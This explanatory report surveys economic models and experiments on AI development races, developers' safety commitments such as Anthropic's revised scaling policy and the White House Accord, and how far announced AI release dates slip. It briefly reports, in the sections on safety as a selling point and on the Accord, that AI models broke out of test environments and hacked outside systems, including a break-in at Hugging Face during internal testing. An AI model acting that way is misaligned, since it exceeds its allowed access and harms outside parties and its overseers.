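Suppose team A has a capability of 0.9, team B has 0.6, both know this, and enmity is 1. If A chose complete safety, its score would be −0.1, and B could beat it with any safety level below 0.7. A would have to cut its precautions to stay ahead, and B could then cut further, until A's safety reached 0.3. At that point B could catch up only by taking no precautions at all, which would make a disaster certain. A wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. A would also have won if both teams had chosen complete safety, so the race added this risk without changing the winner.

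When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity were 0.5, A would choose a safety level of 0.6 and the chance of disaster would fall to 40%. B would be less willing to risk a disaster to stop A from succeeding, because B would gain something from A's success. Close races are the most dangerous. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a 90% chance of disaster.

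Armstrong and colleagues also average over all the capabilities that teams might have. With capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
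| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Adding teams usually raises the danger. A team's shortcuts can cause a disaster only if that team wins, and more rivals make it less likely to win, so it expects less harm from each shortcut. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. Then only weak teams take shortcuts, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

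The researchers were surprised to find that teams take more risks when they know how they compare with their rivals. A team without that information has no particular reason to gamble, but a team that knows it is weak does, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. This seems to count against asking developers to be open about their progress, but the result depends on each team making a single choice, with no chance to see what the others did and respond.

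The model also assumes that the race ends once one developer wins. The market for agents has no such end, since the lead has changed several times and a developer that loses it can try again with its next model. The assumption fits better if automated AI research gives the first developer to achieve it a permanent lead, as some developers fear.

The size of the effect also depends on how much speed a team gains by skipping safety work. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, two teams that knew nothing about their capabilities would choose complete safety even at an enmity of 1. Nobody has measured this trade-off for a frontier developer, so the model is more useful for showing whether each factor raises or lowers the danger than for estimating how large the danger is.

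### Eighteen months or 69

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how much faster competing developers move than they would under a common rule. In his main example, three developers each choose what share of their computing power to use to make models more capable. The race covers a "takeoff period", from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Going slower gives safety research more time to reduce the danger at each level of capability.

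Gan distinguishes two forces that speed up the race. The first is competition for a commercial prize, which a developer is more likely to win if it arrives earlier, although nobody's odds change if all three developers arrive earlier together. The second is shared danger, because each developer's speed endangers all three businesses but the developer weighs only the threat to its own.

He measures both forces by asking how much danger a month's delay must remove before a developer will accept it:

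```
required reduction = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π
```

Here *N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount later profits, *κ* is how much each month's head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake. Gan uses three developers, a discount rate of 0.25%, a *κ* of 7.5% and a prize worth half the total. The formula gives 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. Under a rule that bound all of them, the developers would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.25%.

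| Situation | Computing spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The same three, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

These inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on research, then set the strength of the contest so that they would choose that split. The model therefore can't show that real developers are racing, or how dangerous it would be if they were.

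The results depend on the starting danger. When it is 75%, the contest explains about 65% of the difference between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two orders in which the forces can be removed. When it is 25%, the contest's share falls to 44%. Below about 12%, no contest, however strong, would make developers spend half their computing on research.

The 69 months also shouldn't be read as a recommended delay. Spending 0.06% of computing on research is close to stopping it, and the model leaves out the benefits customers would lose by waiting and the harm a catastrophe would do to anyone other than the developers.

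If one developer alone cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, a large drop but only 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. The developer that cuts its research arrives about four years after its rivals, and by the model's formulas its chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about 1%. Its expected payoff drops by roughly a fifth even though it is more likely to survive. Each rival's payoff more than doubles, so every developer would prefer that another slow down first.

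Gan agrees with Armstrong and colleagues that more competitors increase the risk of catastrophe. Two developers would take about 28 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe, and four would take about 15 months, with an 81% chance.

Gan's model also implies that complete openness would slow the race to its pace under the common rule. If every developer published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, so nobody would gain from hurrying. Today's open-weight releases are far from this, because developers publish finished models after a delay and keep much of their research private. Publication would also help foreign rivals, an effect Gan leaves out.

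### Keeping pace with safety

Developers in both of these models choose once and stick to it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time and react to each other. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in safety research or in public institutions, rises at a steady rate. There is no danger while both firms' capabilities stay below it. Once the leading firm's capabilities exceed it, a disaster can happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The danger usually grows as the firm gets further above the threshold. Pausing doesn't remove the danger immediately, because the firm's existing AI is still ahead of the safeguards.

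What the firms do depends on how high the danger is:

- When it is low, both firms race.
- When it is intermediate, either racing or pacing can sustain itself.
- When it is high, pacing can sustain itself and racing can't.

Under pacing, a firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, while the leader goes only a limited distance above the threshold and then waits for safety research or its rival. When the firms are level and not too far above the threshold, both wait. Each firm does this for its own future profits, without a government requiring it. Faster safety research and more patient firms make pacing easier, but racing can remain self-sustaining even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

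The intermediate case is probably the most useful for policy. Two firms with the same technology and incentives could either race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects the other to do. A credible way to check on a rival could then change the outcome without any new penalty.

Secrecy makes it harder for firms to pace development. If rivals see a firm's models only at release, the firm can build a large lead before they can respond. This is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found. When teams choose only once, knowing that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut corners, but when they keep adjusting, the same knowledge lets each firm match the other's restraint. Frontier developers release several models a year and watch each other closely, so the case where they keep adjusting seems more realistic. They also use unreleased models in their own research, which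 is the kind of hidden lead that makes a pause fragile.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, treats stopping as permanent. When the danger is high compared with profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If they can't monitor each other well, they enter a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the other will stop first.

### A race game with 338 players

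All these models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, instead observed how people behave in a simple race. They paired up participants and had them choose repeatedly between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, describe the rules in detail:

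- A safe move advances a player by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. Unsafe moves also earn more points in each round, whatever the opponent does.
- The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth and every later round there is a 20% chance that it ends, so the average length is nine rounds.
- The player who is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and tied players split them.
- A winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything they earned. The chance is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of their moves that were unsafe. The loser keeps the points from each round and faces no setback.

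The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played unsafe half the time would face a 30% chance of losing everything.

The researchers had registered their main hypotheses before running the experiment, and the data supported none of them. Players chose unsafe moves about as often at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%. Their general willingness to take risks, measured separately, didn't predict their choices either.

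The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. The clearest was that players responded to their opponent's last move. In the most detailed analyses, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if that move had been unsafe. Players who opened with an unsafe move also tended to make more of them later.

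The evidence for an effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. The effect was barely statistically significant when the analysis included players' opening moves (p = 0.048) and not significant when it left them out (p = 0.113). When researchers find a pattern by searching the data after their main hypotheses have failed, they need a new experiment to confirm it.

The rules may explain much of this behaviour. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the opponent always plays safe. A player who also plays safe ties and earns 59 points. A player who makes a single unsafe move wins outright and can expect about 99 points, since even at a maximum risk of 90% that move carries only a 10% chance of a setback. A small lead is worth so many points that the difference between a maximum risk of 60% and one of 90% may hardly have mattered, and copying an opponent's unsafe move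 is a sensible way to avoid losing.

The experiment provides little evidence about how much competition changes companies' behaviour, because every pair competed under the same rules. Measuring that would require a comparison group under less competitive pressure. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend reducing competitive pressure, which is reasonable, but they didn't test it.

The setback in the game also hurt only the winner, whereas a serious AI accident would hurt other people too. Companies have boards, staff and regulators, any of whom might object to a risk that an individual player would take.

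People tend to match what they see their opponent do, and this is the finding most likely to carry over from the game to developers. It fits Fudenberg and Koh's account, in which each firm's restraint depends on the other's. It also suggests that one developer's visible shortcut could spread to others, although a game for points is weak evidence for that. Replacing the people with AI players wouldn't resolve the question. Pham and colleagues had seven language models play and found no common strategy, and some models that could recite the rules lost track of the score.

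### When stopping is in a player's own interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (May 2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues challenge the assumption that racing is always in a country's self-interest. They consider two countries deciding whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically useful work. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none, and they allow a catastrophe to be much worse than losing the race.

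If both countries think a catastrophe would be bad enough, each prefers to pause. If they fear it less, and especially if they are nearly level, both race. In one situation between these two, each country would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. In another, the leader pauses because it would probably win anyway, while the country behind keeps going because it sees a chance to overtake.

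Roussel and colleagues accept that the conditions for a stable moratorium currently look limited, but argue that they are becoming more likely because people increasingly see the danger. They cite polling in which 64% of Americans said superintelligence shouldn't be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. However, governments may not act on such polls.

The argument applies to companies only by analogy, and a company is in a weaker position than a country because it can pause only its own work. A government that decides to pause can make every developer in its territory pause too, imposing the common rule that Gan's developers lack.

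Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a draft from the same month, argues that even an enormous shared catastrophe won't deter racers. In simplified form, a player compares two payoffs:

```
deploy first:                 (1 − p) × W − p × D
wait while a rival deploys:   (1 − p) × L − p × D
```

Here *p* is the chance of catastrophe, *D* is its cost, *W* is the value of winning and *L* is the value of losing. The cost of catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when the player compares them. Suppose *p* is 20%, *W* is 10, *L* is 0 and *D* is 100. Deploying first is worth −12 and waiting is worth −20, so the player deploys even though it expects a loss. Tan calls the conditions that produce this result the "suicide region" and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

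The two papers disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about the rival. If the rival will deploy either way, waiting doesn't prevent the catastrophe, and Tan is right. If the rival would also wait, the second payoff becomes roughly zero in this example, which is better than −12, and the size of the catastrophe matters again. Tan argues that his assumption suits a race already under way.

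Today's developers are probably somewhere in between, because a pause by the leader would also slow its followers, though perhaps not for long.

Tan suggests making developers liable for the harm they cause and requiring the winner to share the prize. Liability could deter companies from causing accidents that courts and claimants would survive. Collecting damages might be impossible after the worst outcomes, but Tan argues that the threat of liability could still deter companies beforehand.

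### Safety as a selling point

Competition can also make products safer when customers can see the difference. Businesses have reason to prefer an agent that won't leak their data, and Anthropic published the prompt-injection tests in which its agents did better than OpenAI's. But this pressure doesn't address every risk. Customers had no way of knowing that models were breaking out of test environments inside the companies, and a buyer gains little personally from a lower risk of a global catastrophe.

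OpenAI argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that releasing models early is itself a safety measure. On this view, gradual releases let people discover problems while the systems are still fairly weak, and give governments and institutions time to adapt. If a developer kept a model secret until it was very powerful, society would face all the model's problems at once.

This is partly true. Real-world use of Claude Code, for example, showed that people rarely refuse its permission requests. Release also makes a developer's progress visible, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, visible progress makes pacing easier.

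But the argument for releasing models in small steps doesn't justify cutting the testing before each step. It also depends on having enough time between releases to learn. If agents' time horizons double every few months, a legislature that takes two years to respond to one generation of agents will be regulating a very different one by the time it finishes. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face happened during internal testing, so neither delaying release nor releasing earlier would have prevented it.

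### Anthropic's pausing commitment

The clearest case of a developer changing a safety commitment because of its rivals is Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023, the policy had committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind what those models could do. The third version dropped that unconditional commitment.

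Anthropic's stated reason was that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe. If developers with weaker protections carried on, they would set the pace of development, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research at the frontier.

Under the new policy, Anthropic would consider delaying development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks, and separately set out what it thought the whole industry should do.

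This resembles the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which only the leader waits. In practice, it may be hard to tell who the leader is. If several developers adopted the same condition and each thought a rival might be ahead, none would stop.

Gan's model partly supports Anthropic's reasoning, because in it a developer that slows down alone gives up a lot for a limited reduction in danger. That reasoning is also convenient for a company that wants to keep building. The change shows how little a voluntary policy binds its author, because Anthropic wrote the old commitment and was free to remove it. Removing it doesn't show that Anthropic skipped a safeguard on any particular model.

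### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

Five months later, on 28 July, employees of the leading developers published "Pacing the Frontier", the petition in which they say that no company can slow down alone. Willison (2026) counts 1,324 signatories, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had helped shape the wording and that pacing AI development was "in everyone's interest".

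In the statement, the signatories ask the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let countries "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the purpose as being able to slow down if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories commit to nothing themselves, so they can keep working at full speed.

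Developers that can't verify each other's restraint have good reason not to slow down, so verification tools could matter more than another pledge. In September, Amodei called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis soon expressed support. They also mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies.

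### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, together with leaders of six companies: Nvidia, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of checks that companies building frontier models should set up:

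1. Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
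4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe all of this as voluntary. The Accord creates no new regulation and has no penalties, though it leaves open the possibility that the measures might one day become law. It doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, and it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

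Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the "constitution" "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start". Even so, if a company follows it, outsiders and board members will examine the company's controls and may notice things that managers under pressure would rather ignore.

Gan applies his model to the Accord and concludes that it wouldn't slow the race, because each developer would still gain as much from speeding up. If every developer raised the share of computing it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, racing developers would also raise the share they spend on research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited their speed.

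This probably exaggerates how much developers would offset the benefits of safety work. Using 25% of computing for safety and 75% for research leaves none for customers, whom a company that depends on revenue has to serve. It is still true that an audit can find that a company's controls are working without showing whether the company is moving too fast.

An agreement among competitors to slow down could also violate antitrust law. Gan notes that even the Accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns. A government that wanted a common limit on speed might therefore have to impose one, or at least make clear that companies could legally agree to one.

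On the day of the signing, OpenAI was launching new products, including a personal assistant. According to Basu, *The New York Times* reported during Altman's keynote speech that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If accurate, the report is more direct evidence of a safety failure than any theoretical model can provide, but it doesn't establish that the executives dismissed the warnings because they feared rivals.

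OpenAI also showed some restraint by slowing work on its Astra model in 2026. Altman said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he saw investors as another source of pressure. At the same time, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

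## How far do announced release dates shift, and why?

Customers, investors and rivals plan around the release dates developers announce for their next systems. Developers meet some of these dates exactly and miss others by more than a year. How late a product looks depends on which statement counts as the promise and which release counts as fulfilling it.

### What counts as an announced date

As Amazon tried to rebuild its voice assistant, Alexa, around a language model, three different dates emerged for an early version. In September 2023, Amazon wrote in a post that American customers would get a free preview "soon". Dave Limp, who then ran the company's devices business, said in an interview that anybody with an Echo speaker would get the preview "by the end of the year" (Rev, *Amazon Rolls Out Generative A.I. Alexa Transcript*). *Amazon unveils its long-awaited AI version of the Alexa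 voice assistant* (Day and Gurman, 2025) reports that the internal target for a test version was early 2024.

Only Limp's remark set a public deadline. "Soon" doesn't specify a date, and an internal target isn't a promise to anyone outside the company, although it may be better evidence of what the company expected.

Release dates in press reports need the same care. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Nears Launch of AI Agent Tool to Automate Tasks for Users* (2024), citing one unnamed person, reported that OpenAI's leaders told staff on 13 November 2024 that they planned to release Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in January. If OpenAI had released it later, it would have missed an internal target rather than a date it had promised customers.

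Vague release windows are the hardest to judge. On 7 March 2025, Apple said a more personal version of Siri would take "longer than we thought" and that it expected to deliver it "in the coming year", according to 9to5Mac's *Apple officially delays its ‘more personalized’ version of Siri*. Apple was 191 days late if "the coming year" meant the next twelve months, but on time if it meant 2026, as Apple executives later said it did.

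In the calculations below, the deadline is the last day of the release window, so "January" means 31 January. This is generous to developers, but it avoids calling a release late while the window is still open.

### How a small release can meet a deadline

Amazon's second promise shows why the kind of release matters. On 26 February 2025, the company unveiled the rebuilt assistant as Alexa+, which could book restaurants and arrange home repairs. Amazon (2025) said it would start reaching American customers "in the next few weeks" and then arrive in waves. Panos Panay, Limp's successor, said the rollout would start in March.

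Amazon announced the start of the rollout on 31 March, the last day available. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, in *Alexa+ Minus the Users?*, jokes that the rollout might have reached one user for one second. He also cites internal documents, seen by *The Washington Post*, showing that some features from the February event, including ordering a takeaway by talking through what to eat, were at least two months away.

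Amazon reported about 100,000 Alexa+ users on 1 May, or one for every 5,000 Alexa devices it had sold by 2023. In mid-May it said that hundreds of thousands of customers had access, mostly people who had asked for it. Business Day's *Alexa+, tell me where you are* (2025) reports that Reuters still couldn't find a user whose identity it could confirm, and that Amazon declined to put one forward.

Alexa+ became available to everyone in the United States on 4 February 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Alexa+ AI Assistant to All US Users After Yearlong Rollout* (2026). That was 310 days after the limited release. Access expanded gradually between the two dates, and Amazon (2026) reports that tens of millions of people had joined the early access programme by the end. Amazon had promised only to start the release in March, and it did. But a customer who bought an Echo expecting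 Alexa+ in March might have waited months for it.

Operator is a milder example. It appeared on 23 January 2025, within the planned month, but OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) limits it to American subscribers on the Pro plan, which cost $200 a month. The November plan had also included access through OpenAI's API, which lets programmers use a model in their own software. OpenAI was still only promising API access at launch, according to *Computer Use Gains Momentum*. Selected developers got the underlying model on 11 March, 39 days after the end of January.

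A limited release can be a sensible way to find faults before they affect millions of people. But comparing one company's limited release with another's general release makes the first company look faster than it was.

### How to calculate slip

Slip is the number of days between the promised date and the release. Relative slip divides this by the time customers originally expected to wait:

```
slip = release date − promised date
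relative slip = slip / (promised date − date of the promise)
```

A negative slip means the release was early. The relative figure matters because a month's delay is minor for a product promised two years ahead but serious for one promised for the following week. But it can make a small slip look large, since almost any delay is a large share of a very short wait.

OpenAI's open-weight model is a good test of these definitions because its date moved so often. OpenAI announced it on 31 March 2025, and Willison (2025) quotes chief operating officer Brad Lightcap promising it "in the coming months". In April, people familiar with the work said that the model was at a very early stage and that OpenAI was aiming for early summer, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI seeks to make its upcoming ‘open’ AI model best-in-class* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer* reports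 that the original plan was to release it before the end of June.

In a 10 June post reproduced in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is delaying its next model* (2025), Sam Altman wrote that people should expect the model "later this summer but not june". He said the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing", but didn't say what. A month later, the press expected the model the following week. Altman confirmed that plan only when he cancelled it. He wanted more safety tests and a closer look at "high-risk areas", and he gave no new date.

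The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) also quotes Aidan Clark, who led the model's development, explaining OpenAI's caution: "This one can't be deprecated." A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

The model finally appeared on 5 August in two sizes, which OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes. Measured against the end of June, it was 36 days late. The original wait had been 91 days, so the relative slip was 36/91, or 40%. Other statements give very different results for the same release:

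| Date of statement | Expected release | Last day of the window | Result on 5 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | "In the coming months" | None | On time |
| April (press reports) | By the end of June | 30 June | 36 days late |
| 10 June | Later in the summer | 22 September | 48 days early |
| 10 July (press reports) | The following week | 18 July | 18 days late |
| 12 July | No date | None | Slip can't be calculated |

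OpenAI delayed the model twice, though it met every deadline it set in public. The June target is the fairest one to measure the delay against, because people were planning around it, as Altman acknowledged when he said "not june." However, the exact form of that target comes from press reports.

OpenAI admitted the first delay only 20 days before the end of June, and the second within days of the planned launch. Apple also postponed the Siri features just before they were due, according to Axios' *Delays cast a cloud over Apple Intelligence* (2025). In both cases, until the release date was very close, the lack of an announced delay was little evidence that the company would meet it.

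### Twelve promises

In the table below, each later promise about the same product has its own row, because a company can miss one date and meet the next. "Model" marks a general model that developers can build agents on.

| Product | Promise | Due | Revisions | Limited release | General release | Reason stated or reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa with generative AI (agent) | September 2023, executive's remark | End of 2023 | Early 2024, internally | 31 March 2025 | 4 February 2026 | Unreliable answers, old software |
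| More personal Siri (agent) | June 2024, company announcement | Within a year | "In the coming year", then autumn 2026 | Summer 2026, testers | 14 September 2026 | Quality |
| Operator (agent) | November 2024, staff meeting | January 2025 | None | 23 January 2025 | July 2025, as ChatGPT Agent | On time |
| GPT-5 (model) | February 2025, Altman's remark | "Weeks/months" | "A few months" | None | 7 August 2025 | Difficulty combining models, computing |
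| DeepSeek R2 (model) | February 2025, press report | Early May 2025 | None announced | None | None under that name in 2025 | Trouble with Chinese chips |
| Alexa+ (agent) | February 2025, company announcement | March 2025 | None | 31 March 2025 | 4 February 2026 | Start on time, some features late |
| OpenAI's open-weight model | March 2025, company announcement | June 2025, from press reports | Later in summer, mid-July, no date | None | 5 August 2025 | Research advance, safety tests |
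| o3 and o4-mini (models) | 4 April 2025, Altman's post | "A couple of weeks" | None | None | 16 April 2025 | On time |
| Llama 4 Behemoth, Meta (model) | Internal target, reported in May 2025 | April 2025 | June, then autumn or later | None | None in 2025 | Too little improvement |
| DeepSeek model for agents | September 2025, press report | End of 2025 | None | None | 1 December 2025, as V3.2 | On time |
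| GPT-5.2 (model) | Internal target, reported in December 2025 | Later in December | 9 December | None | 11 December 2025 | Rival's launch |
| Siri AI (agent) | Summer 2026, company announcement | Autumn 2026 | None | Summer 2026, testers | 14 September 2026 | On time |

Several rows in the table required a judgement, including the one for Siri. Apple's *iOS 18 makes iPhone more personal, capable, and intelligent than ever* (2024) described a new Siri as part of Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features. It said that Apple Intelligence would arrive in beta "this fall" but gave no separate date for Siri. Elsewhere, Apple said that some features would follow over the next year. The table uses that later deadline, which makes Siri 461 days late. Using "this fall" would make it 632 days late.

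Apple released the new Siri to the public on 14 September 2026 as a beta in English, with five more languages due in October (Apple, 2026). This counts as a general release because anyone with a suitable device could use it. Apple had given the date as "this fall", so after two years of delay it had evidently set a schedule it could keep. Testers already had the software that summer. One of them, Christoffel (2026), wrote in *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for* that after a month's use he thought it delivered what he wanted.

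DeepSeek also may not have met its target. Bloomberg had reported that the Chinese company wanted an agent by the end of 2025. In December, DeepSeek released V3.2, which it said was built for agents, but that isn't quite the same as a finished agent that customers can use.

For the promises with usable dates, the calculation gives:

| Promise | Original wait | Slip to first release | Relative slip | Slip to general release |
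|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa preview, 2023 | 102 days | 456 days | 447% | 766 days |
| More personal Siri | 365 days | About a year | About 100% | 461 days |
| Operator, API access | 79 days | 39 days | 49% | No date promised |
| Open-weight model | 91 days | 36 days | 40% | 36 days |
| Alexa+, 2025 | 33 days | 0 days | 0% | No date promised |
| Operator, preview | 79 days | −8 days | −10% | No date promised |
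| o3 and o4-mini | 14 days | −2 days | −14% | −2 days |
| DeepSeek model for agents | 118 days | −30 days | −25% | −30 days |

An average of these figures would mean very little. The list is hand-picked, and it contains too many famous delays because those are the ones people write about. It also contains no products launched without an announced date, and cautious companies can avoid being late by launching this way. Five of the twelve promises are OpenAI's, and four concern two voice assistants. The second table shows no slip for R2 and Behemoth because they had not been released, and leaving them out makes the overall record look better than it was.

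This list is also not enough to rank companies by punctuality or to establish that agents slip more than models do. The two longest delays were for agents, but both are old voice assistants that must support hundreds of millions of existing devices, which may matter more than their being agents. A better study would record every promise on the day a company made it, decide in advance how to treat vague release windows, and then wait to see when each product came out.

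What the cases can do is show that slips of very different sizes happen, and give some idea of what causes them.

### When the demonstration works better than the product

Siri is the best-documented case of a product that wasn't reliable enough to release. Willison (2025) quotes a Bloomberg report of an internal meeting at which Robby Walker, who ran the Siri team, said that the new features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. A demonstration can show one of the successes, but a customer who makes three requests would get correct results for all of them about half the time at 80% reliability, and about 30% of the time at two-thirds.

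Apple had already advertised the features, and it withdrew one of the adverts. Walker thought that competitors might have released the features as they were. If so, some developers that seem punctual may have lower standards, and a delay may be the more responsible choice. Readers can't tell from a release date alone whether a developer was punctual or accepted a lower standard.

Alexa had a similar problem with an additional cause. Amazon had built the old assistant to fetch prewritten replies, but a language model generates new ones, so the company had to do more than replace one component. Day and Gurman report that some devices stopped working altogether in internal tests. Some early testers found that the new assistant rambled or fell short of ChatGPT. In February 2025 it was still giving wrong answers to test questions, and Amazon delayed the public release by another month, according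 to a *Washington Post* report relayed by Android Authority.

Amazon thought it might have only one good chance to win customers back, which is a strong reason to delay a release. That reason probably applies less to a developer such as OpenAI, whose users expect a new model every few months and forgive the flaws of the last one.

Late software can also delay other products that depend on it. Apple had planned to release a home display in spring 2025, and then in March 2026, when it hoped Siri would be ready. Bloomberg's *Apple Postpones Smart Home Display Launch as It Waits for New AI* (2026) reports that Apple postponed the display again, to later that year, because it needed Siri, which was still not ready.

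### Security, chips and changes of plan

Security problems can delay a product that otherwise works. In May 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves screenshots so that users can search their past activity. It was due on new computers on 18 June. Security researchers found that malicious software could read the stored data, and Microsoft withdrew the feature five days before the launch. Ordinary users got it in April 2025, about ten months late. Although Recall isn't an agent, agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen can see the same private information, such as passwords and bank statements.

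Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection. In January 2025, The Information reported that worry about such attacks was one reason OpenAI had been slower than its rivals to launch an agent. OpenAI's agent, Operator, still met its January target. If the report is right, the delay happened before the company had set a date, so comparing the target date with the actual release date doesn't capture it.

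A shortage of computing power can delay a model during training and again when customers want to use it. DeepSeek's R2 reportedly ran into trouble during training. Reuters reported in February 2025 that the company planned to release R2 in early May, or sooner if possible. In August, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Huawei's chips and had gone back to Nvidia's. DeepSeek didn't confirm the date or the reason, and R2 may also have fallen short in other ways.

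OpenAI had the second problem with GPT-4.5 that February. Altman said the company was out of GPUs, the chips that run AI models, so only its $200-a-month subscribers got the model at first, and others waited about a week. This kind of delay sets a developer back much less than a failed training run, because the developer can launch on time to a few people and add the rest as chips arrive.

Release dates sometimes move because the product has changed. In February 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would make its o3 model part of GPT-5 instead of releasing it separately. Asked about timing, he replied "weeks/months", which is too vague to be a deadline. On 4 April, in a post that Willison reproduces, he announced a "change of plans": OpenAI would release o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, in about two weeks, and GPT-5 "in a few months".

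Altman gave several reasons in the same post: OpenAI thought it could make GPT-5 much better than planned, had found it harder than expected to combine everything into one system, and wanted enough computing power to meet demand. The smaller releases came 12 days later and GPT-5 came after 125 days, so both fitted the new plan. Tom's Guide wrote that GPT-5 was originally planned for May, but named no source. Without that date, there is no good way to tell whether GPT-5 was late, or by how much.

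The same change of plan brought o3's release forward, from no planned release to one two weeks away. This helped customers who wanted a better model in April but hurt those waiting for a single simple product. Slip is measured separately for each product, so it can't capture this trade-off.

### A rival can bring a date forward

Competition also moves releases earlier. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 model drew enormous attention for matching, at a low price, much of what OpenAI's best public models could do. Altman wrote that the new competitor was invigorating and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

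After Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Sam Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI to improve ChatGPT. The Verge then reported that OpenAI had moved the release of GPT-5.2 from later in December to the 9th. The model came out on the 11th, two days after the reported date but earlier than originally planned. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped with the release but wasn't why it came that week.

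Her account and The Verge's aren't easy to reconcile, and outsiders can't tell which is right. Companies rarely announce that they have shortened a schedule, because the original date was usually private, so releases that were moved up are much harder to find than delayed ones. They matter more for safety than delays do, because a developer that brings a launch forward has to do the same tests faster or leave some out.

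### Why people expect to finish sooner than they do

Companies could allow for the many ordinary causes of delay when they set release dates, but people underestimate how long their own work will take, even when they know that similar work has run late before. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy.

In one study from *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 students to predict when they would finish their honours theses. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, which is 64% longer. Only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. They had also estimated how long the work would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and even that estimate averaged only 49 days.

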